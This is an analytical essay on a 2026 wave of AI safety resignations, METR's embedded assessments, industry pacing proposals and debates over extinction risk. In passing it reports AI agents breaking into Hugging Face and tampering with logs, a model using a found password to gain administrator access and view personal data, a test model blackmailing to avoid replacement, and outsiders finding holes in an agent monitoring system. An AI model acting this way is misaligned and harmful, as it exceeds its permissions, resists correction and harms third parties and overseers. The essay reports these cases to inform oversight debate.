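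Embedded assessment is meant to fill this gap by letting outsiders work inside the company. METR's publications from the autumn of 2026 describe several forms of this work. METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and the other on the risks of automated research. At OpenAI, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors the company's own agents for misaligned behaviour, and found a number of new vulnerabilities.

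The OpenAI exercise is good evidence that the two men chose well. OpenAI's monitoring had taken eight days to raise an alarm in July, and the company had promised to improve it. Two outsiders still found new holes in it in three weeks, and the public learned of this.

The limits of the arrangement are clearest in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, a question close to whether recursive self-improvement has begun. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

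According to METR, Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential details that might speed up its competitors. That worry is reasonable even from the standpoint of safety, because details of how a lab uses AI to speed up its research could help its rivals do the same and make the race faster. But the public would need these same details to judge how near the danger is. The assessment lets readers rely on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, but they still cannot check the evidence themselves. METR added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain about it, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

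METR also depends on the companies for access to their models. According to IT之家, Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators permanent access to its models at the level of its own staff. This goes well beyond a six-day visit, but the company could withdraw it. Hires such as Benton and Engels have seen how a lab does its safety work and will have some idea of where to look for weaknesses, knowledge that no access agreement provides. They may also find it harder to be tough on former colleagues, which is one reason to publish the terms of each assessment.

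### The gap in disclosure

Both men told NBC News that they wanted more transparency about incidents involving advanced AI. Benton goes into more detail in his essay, where he calls for companies to disclose more about how fast capabilities are growing and how close they are to recursive self-improvement. He also wants stricter rules on reporting accidents and near-misses, and minimum standards for companies' safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they promise to take at particular levels of danger. Independent assessors would verify that companies follow their frameworks.

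Near-misses are probably the most important item. Industries such as aviation collect reports of these events, which could have caused serious harm but did not, because they reveal faults before anyone dies. OpenAI had a near-miss in late May, when an internal team saw some of the behaviour that later led to the Hugging Face attack. Nobody outside the company learned of it then, and it was Hugging Face that first disclosed the attack itself. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the public would have depended on OpenAI to disclose what happened.

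However, a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. Anthropic discovered its models' January intrusion only in August, while assembling material for METR. The prospect of an outside review led to that discovery, which a reporting law could not have done. Benton's last two demands therefore depend on each other, because reporting rules would inform the public only about incidents a company knows of, and outside assessors give the company a reason to look for the rest.

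### Who belongs to the wave

AFP described the wave without naming anyone, so this section counts a person as part of it if they meet two conditions. They must have left a major AI company between 1 August and 16 September 2026, and by the end of that period they must have publicly warned of human extinction or of a loss of control over AI. Three people are known to meet both conditions.

| Name | Employer | Role | Date left | Date of warning | Next post |
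|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Josh Engels | Google DeepMind | Research scientist, AGI safety and alignment | About 22 August | 11–12 September | METR |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic | Leader of a safety research team | About 28 August | 11 September | METR |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | Pretraining researcher | 8 September | 8 September | None announced |

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) confirms that Coxon worked on the pretraining team, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) dates both his resignation and his warning to the Tuesday. Axios counted three Anthropic researchers who went public that night, but one of them, Evan Hubinger, kept his job, so warnings outnumbered departures that week. Engels is included for his statements about control, not extinction.

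Bilal Chughtai comes closest among those who don't meet the criteria. He worked on AGI safety and alignment as a research engineer at Google DeepMind, and on 14 September he wrote on X that he had "recently resigned". Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026) reports, however, that he left in July, according to his LinkedIn profile. He wrote that he earnestly believed AI "has the potential to kill us all", which echoes Coxon's wording from the week before. He called on the companies to slow their race, accept more transparency and coordinate on a pace that society can absorb.

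His departure therefore falls outside the window, though perhaps only by days. AFP may well have had him in mind, since his warning appeared two days before the AFP interview and newspapers reported it as a new resignation. He did not go to METR. The technology desk of the Chinese portal iFeng, relaying a Bloomberg report, says that he is at BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that trains people in AI safety, and that he remains optimistic that AI can be developed safely.

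Alex Turner wrote on X after Coxon's posts that he had left Google DeepMind in June over similar concerns, according to Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'*. *Why I left Google DeepMind*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a serious reason to resign that concerns how people will use AI that obeys them, rather than extinction. The writer, a former employee, left after Google signed a deal with the Pentagon that contained no restrictions against killer robots or mass surveillance by AI. The writer had sent a proposal to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff, but nothing came of it before Google signed.

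### Departures from OpenAI and moves to rivals

OpenAI lost several people with safety or ethics in their job titles that summer. One was Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics, whose work covered ethical approaches to building models, how people interact with AI, and debates about machine consciousness. Tom's Guide reported her exit on 11 August in *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*, but the report it relied on, the Financial Times' *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*, established that she had left in July without any public announcement. Her departure was not part of the wave, since it came before August and was not a public warning.

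Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, also left in July. Free Press Journal (2026) linked his exit to a reorganisation that brought the safety and research teams closer together, not to any stated disagreement about safety. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also reports the departures of Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of AI safety teams, in July and Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, by the middle of August. Achiam may have left inside the window, but Axios reported only that he had left, and leaving without a warning does not meet the test. These exits may still reflect the state of safety work at OpenAI, but inferring a fear of extinction from them would be guesswork.

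The Google veteran known as "Rif" is probably Rif A. Saurous, whom METR lists among the contributors to its November report on model capabilities. If so, METR had recruited another experienced researcher from the industry. But the listing does not show when he left Google or whether he had warned the public by 16 September, so he is not included in the table.

Other well-known researchers left Google to build AI elsewhere, which is close to the opposite of what Benton and Engels did, though they may worry about AI as much as anyone. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, went to OpenAI in June. Two days after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, said he was going to Anthropic. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google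 the hardest* (2026) attributed such moves to a talent war that had grown fiercer as developers came to believe AGI was near. Fortune (2026) also mentioned David Silver, one of DeepMind's earliest employees, who had left to start his own company, Ineffable Intelligence.

The February resignations came too early to count among these departures, and they had other causes. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Zoë Hitzig had left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said friendly goodbyes the same week. One of them, Jimmy Ba, expected 2026 to be the "most consequential" year for the future of the species, a phrase that, out of context, could be mistaken for a warning.

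The count of three is a minimum. Companies rarely announce the resignation of an ordinary researcher, and even the departure of OpenAI's head of ethics took weeks to reach the press. Someone at OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Microsoft could have left in the same weeks and posted a similar warning to a much smaller audience. The total also depends on the start date. Counting from July would add Chughtai as a fourth, and counting from June would probably add Turner as well.

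## Those who agreed with the warning and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and did not resign, answered Coxon on X the same evening. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of that happening within the next decade above 10%. He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have "a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to find one.

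Stanciuc stressed that the person responsible for the work was describing its state, and that this was not a leak or a bitter exit. Her summary is slightly harsher than the original, because she wrote that Anthropic was not on a path to a plan, while Hubinger wrote only that it was not clearly on one. A company can have promising lines of research without knowing whether they will work on a system smarter than the people testing it.

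Hubinger also judged current models to be low-risk, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*. He was worried about superintelligence that emerges through recursive self-improvement. The two judgements are compatible because they concern different systems. For example, someone could reach 10% by giving superintelligence a 50% chance of appearing within the decade and a 20% chance of killing everyone if it does, even if today's models add almost nothing to the risk. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate that nobody can check against past cases.

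Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could have caused catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is right, a low-risk rating may not stay accurate for long.

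### Marks, Clark and their colleagues

Samuel Marks, who leads scalable oversight at Anthropic, also backed Coxon. Axios quoted him as writing that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly in the next few years. He added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. This partly corroborates Coxon's report that senior people are more frightened than they sound in public. Marks made the claim under his own name while still in his job, but he works at the same company and gave no figures.

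Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice-president of research, posted a few hours before Coxon, so he could not have been responding to Coxon. He wrote that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast. He was not sure, but he was sure it would be good to have an answer to "What would a successful pace look like?" Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) includes his post, relaying a CNN report of 16 September. Clark did not predict extinction or endorse a slowdown, so he belongs with those who had doubts about the pace, a larger group than those who shared Coxon's fear.

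Two days earlier, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had gone further in calling for a slowdown. He argued that no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). The same day, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were working 3.1 workdays for every human workday. So at least two of the people running OpenAI's research were worried about speed before Coxon resigned.

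CNN found that dozens of Coxon's colleagues in the industry had publicly supported his statements. One researcher who had recently left a lab told CNN that a majority of the community would see "some chance" of AI killing everyone, a phrase that covers even very small probabilities. Drake Thomas, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% higher chance of surviving. He insisted that he and his colleagues were simply scared, not engaged in elaborate marketing.

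### The case for staying

The only reason Hubinger gives in his reply for staying is that he believes Anthropic is trying. Amodei explains the reasoning more fully in his September essay and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

He starts from the fact that a sizable number of organisations can build powerful AI. If one stops, others will still build it, and the benefits may go elsewhere or the power may pass to authoritarian states. Stanciuc described the same trap, in which the least worried competitor takes the lead.

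In Amodei's view, it matters who leads because the risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that AI carries a set probability of disaster, so a careful developer in the lead would face a smaller risk than a careless one.

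Safety research also needs strong models to study. Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time could not deceive, manipulate or act coherently in the world. He wrote that slowing down to study their alignment would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models do show these behaviors, and researchers outside the labs may never see the newest ones. Benton and Engels implicitly accepted this when they left for METR, which negotiates access to the labs' models.

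Finally, a leading lab can raise the standard for everyone, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". In his example, when a recruit chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asked the recruit to give that reason to the companies they had turned down. He claimed that after a few such messages, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes exert similar pressure. A lab with a large business can also argue for regulation without rivals dismissing it as the complaint of a company that has fallen behind.

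The case for staying is simpler for an individual safety researcher. Anthropic will train its next model whether or not Hubinger works there, and whoever replaced him might be less worried or less able. If the risk of extinction is 10% and one researcher's work lowers it to 9.9%, that work saves about eight million lives in expectation. Almost no other job offers as much, so someone who shares Coxon's fear has an unusually strong reason to stay, provided that the work does lower the risk. Staff told CNN that their bargaining power would shrink as models learned to do their jobs, so the opportunity may also be brief.

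Although Coxon resigned, he presumably agrees that it matters who leads, since he considers Anthropic more responsible than OpenAI. But he rejects the premise that the race will go on whatever Anthropic does. On 15 September he wrote that Anthropic had "largely initiated" the race to self-improving AI and had justified it with "a belief in its inevitability". In his view, OpenAI had to drop projects such as Sora, its video generator, because Anthropic was "going for the jugular".

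If that is right, Anthropic cannot treat the race as something others impose on it, because they are hurrying partly in response to its own speed. Coxon had worked at OpenAI until that spring and may have seen this happen, though a company can have several reasons to drop a product. According to Slashdot, he disagreed with Anthropic's leaders specifically over whether the United States and China could ever negotiate an alternative. Coxon thinks an agreement is still possible, but someone who rules it out has to choose between racing and losing.

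Amodei concedes part of the objection, writing that being ahead makes the Race to the Top work better but "also accelerates the field". He thinks that Anthropic's record justifies this trade-off, and that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead to keep to its mission. In a footnote, he adds that a company can push others to improve to some extent without leading. Mowshowitz (2026) draws on this admission in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic's example draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better safety, and that this is a bad trade-off if Anthropic's own safety standard is still woefully inadequate.

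The argument for staying has another weakness, regardless of who started the race. However dangerous AI becomes, a rival may be about to take the lead, so the same reasoning could keep a lab building until disaster strikes. The argument needs a point at which the lab would slow down, or a way to get everyone to slow down together.

### Amodei's September essay

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described AI as moving much faster than politics. It compared political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. By Saturday 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei had also decided that AI needed to slow down.

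He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face attack had also persuaded him that every frontier company should act as if the failure had been its own. He estimated that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment. Pacing, as he defined it, means that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. It does not mean halting training.

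Amodei proposed a plan in three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators:** each frontier company gives a team of outsiders, such as METR, ongoing access like that of an employee.
- **Democratic coordination:** companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination:** democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

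Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. They would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as finished models. Assessing training would extend their checks to unreleased models, such as the one that led the July attack. Amodei wrote that coordination between companies needs government support because some forms of it are legally difficult. Benton had raised the same antitrust problem the day before.

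The other executives responded quickly. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said this had been a primary topic of recent discussions at OpenAI. In a post that Manton Reece reproduced on his blog, he promised evaluators the same access that Anthropic had pledged. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Elon Musk, who owns xAI, gave his support in three words, according to the headline of IBTimes UK's *Altman Matches Anthropic's AI Auditor Pledge While Musk Offers Three-Word Slowdown Backing* (2026). CNN counted Musk as having agreed to embedded evaluators too, although a three-word statement could hardly have set out the terms.

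This was remarkable agreement among competitors, but it was mostly about the general direction. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted that it was unclear how far the companies would go in imposing new limits. Altman's promise concerned access, and nobody had yet named a model they would delay training or a capability they would temporarily not develop.

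David Karpf, who has analyzed technology executives' manifestos for years, agreed with Amodei about the race to the bottom but disagreed about who could stop it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it deplored and preparing to sell shares to the public. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the share sale.

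Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf's best point is that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank that ignores them. METR can publish what it finds, subject to the terms of its access, but it cannot fine Anthropic or stop a training run. Its presence still makes a broken promise easier to notice, which has some value while companies care about their reputations.

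### The standards body

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a joint standards body before Amodei's essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the companies were exploring self-regulation modelled on the US regulator of brokers and investment firms.

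That regulator is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Stan (2026) named the new body in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* and noted that the labs had first wanted federal oversight. By 24 September they were going ahead without it and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

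The change removes much of what makes FINRA work. FINRA is a private organisation, but US law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join it, and a federal agency supervises it. FINRA can fine its members or bar them from the business. A lab could leave a purely voluntary authority if it disliked a ruling, and would have no obligations to it if it never joined. Meta is not one of the three companies behind the plan, and according to a Slashdot headline from the same week, Mark Zuckerberg's view is that safety is up to each AI company.

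A voluntary body could still help the labs agree on how to test for dangerous abilities or what counts as a near-miss, and legislators could later turn those standards into law. But the body would be least dependable when one member believes breaking a rule would win the race, which is the situation Coxon worries about.

### The November proposals

In his second essay, Amodei moved closer to Karpf's position and now asked for legislation. He proposed five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the whole frontier. Government would be able to block risky training. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

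The delay would give evaluators two or three months to look for hidden flaws in each new model before that model could pass them on to the next. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly people can find the flaws. OpenAI's leaders did not grasp the significance of May's warning signs until July.

Amodei also wanted the law to set a minimum standard. States could go further in most areas, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz, who criticised much of the essay, strongly agreed with both points.

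Amodei still opposed a general pause, which he called infeasible and undesirable. He wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. With the right choices, he argued, people could make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz complained that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. They can both be right if Amodei means what careful developers could eventually achieve, but then his estimate depends on unfinished research.

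Amodei argued that the United States has other ways to restrain China, such as controls on chip exports, and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. That concession supports Coxon's argument. If American companies can slow down without losing their lead, fear of China is a weaker reason for them to race, though it remains a reason not to stop altogether.

OpenAI followed with its own proposal on 30 November. As The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported, Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Amodei's speed limit instead sets a time between generations. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

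A limit on ability requires a way to measure it, and Pachocki suggested perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word. If the probabilities it gives to the words that actually follow have a geometric average of one eighth, its perplexity is 8, the same as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. A lower score means better prediction. Perplexity is appealing because it is a single number that pretraining steadily improves.

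Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic founder, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit based on it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. That is a serious drawback, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks without improving its ability to predict text, and it is the stage of training that can reward cheating. Amodei's waiting period has a similar problem, because a regulator would have to decide when a new model counts as "much stronger".

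### Anthropic's changed pledge, and what binds the companies

Anthropic once promised to pause the training of more powerful models, whatever its competitors did, if its safety measures could not keep up with the models' abilities. It made this promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023.

Anthropic gave up that unilateral promise in February 2026, in the third version of the policy. It reasoned that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reported that Anthropic would instead match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and would delay development if its leaders believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

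By September, both conditions arguably held. Karpf thought Anthropic was winning, and the company's head of alignment science put the risk of extinction above 10%. But Anthropic's leaders decide whether the conditions apply, and they could reasonably doubt that they were ahead because OpenAI was training a successor to Astra. In November, Amodei wrote that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he didn't name a test result that would change his mind.

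None of the promises made that autumn is legally binding by itself. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, as it offered to, but it could end the arrangement. Altman's matching promise is equally voluntary. The speed limit and OpenAI's capability limits were still proposals in early December, and the executives who support them had not bound their companies to wait for one another.

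California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that Amodei's November essay mentions, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for a company that may soon be worth $2 trillion. A developer may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so Anthropic could still have dropped its pledge to pause under this law.

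## What the doubters say, and how much a resignation proves

Some of the bluntest replies to Coxon came from the US government. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reported that President Trump spoke of "hoaxes" and that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a doom loop. Neither phrase addresses Coxon's argument, and the Pentagon was not neutral about Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the Pentagon had designated the company a national security risk in a dispute over its refusal to allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic was challenging the designation in court.

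Other critics questioned Coxon's experience. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes a reply from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Coxon had actually spent four months at Anthropic, and more than two years at OpenAI before that.

Researchers outside the big labs made a better case, and most of them see dangers in AI. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. But in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) wanted a debate about biological risks and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus worries about a few companies gaining too much power. In *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, Albergotti (2026) argued that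 people who blindly believe the extinction warnings will miss the economic and social upheaval that AI may bring.

### Whether talk of doom pays

According to Axios, critics say Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them as the dominant companies. Warning that a technology could end the world also advertises it, because the warning implies that the technology is very powerful.

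Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, makes a version of this charge but accepts that people at the labs believe what they say. He argues that a decade of such talk has made the frontier companies richer and more powerful, because venture capitalists "toss in billions more" each time. He offers no way to separate this effect from the appeal of a fast-growing business, which would attract investors even without talk of extinction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the quarter before.

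Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and now has his own AI company, AMI Labs, also dismisses the warnings. But he called them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He and Marcus could both be right if the warnings attract investors but frighten everyone else.

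The claim that Coxon resigned as a stunt for the stock market listing is weaker. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) granted that the warnings had long helped Anthropic stand out as the careful lab. But no bank selling Anthropic's shares would want the company's head of alignment science to announce, weeks before investor meetings, that there was no plan for superintelligence.

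Coxon's own finances also partly count against the charge. As Fortune (2026) noted, he left Anthropic before any of his shares vested, which shields him from the suspicion that he was trying to profit from its listing. He still holds equity in OpenAI, so he would profit if fear raised the value of the whole industry, but it is hard to see how his message would do that. An OpenAI shareholder who cared only about money would not have told the world that many people at the company had not absorbed the stakes, or raised the possibility of a ban on improving models.

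Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* does not give the value of either holding, so the size of his sacrifice is unclear. Resigning may also have won him an audience for the commentary he was thinking of writing. Lambert pointed out that the former employee had arranged the Wall Street Journal story before he posted, and suspected that he had asked AI safety groups to spread the word. Lambert considered this normal practice and thought nobody had foreseen how many people the posts would reach. Someone who sincerely expected a catastrophe would also want publicity.

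His sacrifice does not clear the executives, who still have a great deal to gain, and the charge about regulation fits them better than it fits him. Audits and risk assessments cost a small company about as much as a large one, and Anthropic, with about $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count, can afford them more easily than a start-up can. Legislators can reduce this advantage by exempting small developers, as California did by aiming its frontier AI law at large ones. A temporary ban on better models might protect the leading companies from being overtaken, but it would also halt the growth their investors are paying for, so it would be a strange thing for an incumbent to want. A rule that suits Anthropic may still make AI safer, so the company's motives are not enough to judge the rule by.

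### What Anthropic told investors

The day after Coxon resigned, the AI investor Azeem Azhar proposed a test of whether Anthropic meant what its staff were saying. In a post that SiliconANGLE quoted, he wrote that if the company was "intellectually honest", the risk of extinction had to appear in its S-1, the prospectus a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the lawyers would word it.

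Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its IPO prospectus. By late September Reuters had seen an early version that included a warning about the end of humanity, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026). The prospectus became public on 26 October, without a share price. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus.

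Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. It also warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident.

Anthropic therefore passed Azhar's test, but it had good legal reasons to include the sentence whatever its executives privately believed. US law requires companies to disclose the risks that matter to investors, and shareholders find it harder to sue later over a risk that a company has disclosed. Hubinger had also said publicly that AI could kill everyone, so leaving the subject out would have invited awkward questions.

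The filing's wording is also milder than Hubinger's. State of AI had predicted that the lawyers would describe the risk of extinction as a risk of regulatory trouble, reputational damage and legal liability. They did so only in part, since the filing still uses the word "existential". But where Anthropic warns that its models may develop too fast for adequate safety measures, it lists the consequences as safety incidents, "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, complained that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger.

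Other parts of the prospectus do more to support Coxon. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic's central business plan is to "close the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic also says that it will not slow down alone, beyond letting in embedded evaluators. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company also admitted that pursuing the best models could push capabilities ahead of its ability to develop safety measures. Anthropic thus described itself to investors much as Coxon had described it seven weeks earlier, as a company that understood the danger and felt it had to race anyway.

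### Alarming behaviour in artificial tests

Much of the behaviour that worries the people who resigned appeared in tests. Yicai's *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练* (2026) says that models mostly deceive people or evade monitoring in extreme situations that researchers have built on purpose, and that this is not enough to infer that humanity faces extinction within a few years.

Anthropic discloses in its prospectus that AI models, including its own, have shown behaviour resembling blackmail. In the best-known case, from 2025, its researchers gave a model access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that the model was about to be replaced and that the person responsible was having an affair. The researchers had deliberately left it few ways to avoid replacement other than blackmail. The experiment showed that a model could resort to blackmail under this pressure, but not how often one would do so in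 ordinary use.

LeCun applies the objection to the Hugging Face attack. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini, and he blamed sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". He considers such incidents entirely preventable. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, likewise held OpenAI's management responsible.

LeCun is right about the sandboxes, and Anthropic's incidents also began with badly configured tests. But nobody at OpenAI asked the agents to break into another company or tamper with logs.

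A test is also no longer artificial once it affects people who never agreed to take part. In one of Anthropic's incidents, according to Mills, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access to an outside system, then collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that its models had pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight.

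That finding is a good argument against seeing these incidents as attempted takeovers, but Engels's worry about reliability still applies, because a model that causes harm while single-mindedly pursuing its task is also unreliable.

LeCun's claim that the incidents were preventable can also support concern about the companies. If two of the richest AI companies could not keep today's models inside a test, people have less reason to trust them with models that are better at getting out. Forlini noted that an OpenAI safety researcher had that same week named the labs' weak grasp of cybersecurity as one of the main reasons AI might do great harm. So the incidents are fairly strong evidence that the labs control their models poorly, but weak evidence about extinction.

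### What a personal probability means

A weather forecaster's 10% forecasts are well calibrated if it rains on about a tenth of the days they cover. Nobody can check a 10% chance of human extinction this way, because it has never happened and nobody would be left to check if it did. Hubinger's figure expresses the strength of his belief, and State of AI says such an estimate is "not a measurement".

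Estimates of the probability that AI destroys humanity vary widely. Amodei has put it at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan, while Lambert puts it close to zero. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", according to Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Hinton's opinion is a distinguished one, but it adds no new data.

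The figures are also estimates of different things. Hubinger's is for the death of every human within ten years. Engels's figure of more than 20% is for loss of control, which people might survive. Lambert complained that people use "existential risk" to mean very different things, though he gave Hubinger credit for being clear.

But an estimate near zero is no more a measurement than Hubinger's is. LeCun and Lambert have no record of past superintelligences to base it on, and governments have to decide what to do before such a record can exist. The exact number often matters less than people arguing about it imply, because a regulator who would send inspectors into the labs at a risk of 2% would also send them at 20%.

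Breaking an estimate into its parts helps because people can find evidence about the parts. Lambert and Hubinger disagree mainly about recursive self-improvement. Lambert accepts that progress is very fast and depends heavily on AI tools, and that models are already superhuman in some fields, such as mathematics. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a famous open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids.

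Lambert does not think it follows that AI will soon run its own development. He argues that people will still limit the pace, since they build the models and decide who gets the computing power, and that models remain weak at intuition and creativity. He therefore expects what he calls "lossy self-improvement", in which AI speeds up research but the returns are much smaller than insiders believe. He admits that insiders have often been right about AI's progress, but that does not guarantee they are right about what comes next.

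Two days after Lambert's essay, Amodei wrote that help from AI had already sped up progress drastically since the summer. Lambert could reply that an early speedup may fade once the easy gains are gone. METR's measurements over the next year or two should show which of them is closer to right.

Coxon's forecast that things "could be out of control" by the end of 2027 is only slightly easier to check than a probability of extinction. If 2028 began calmly, his forecast would be less credible but not refuted, because he only said "could".

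### Who leaves, and who joins

Three people is a tiny number compared with the workforces of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also selected themselves, since an employee who thinks the danger is small has no reason to resign over it. Reporters rarely write about employees who keep working as usual, so the public hears from the most worried people and learns little about the rest.

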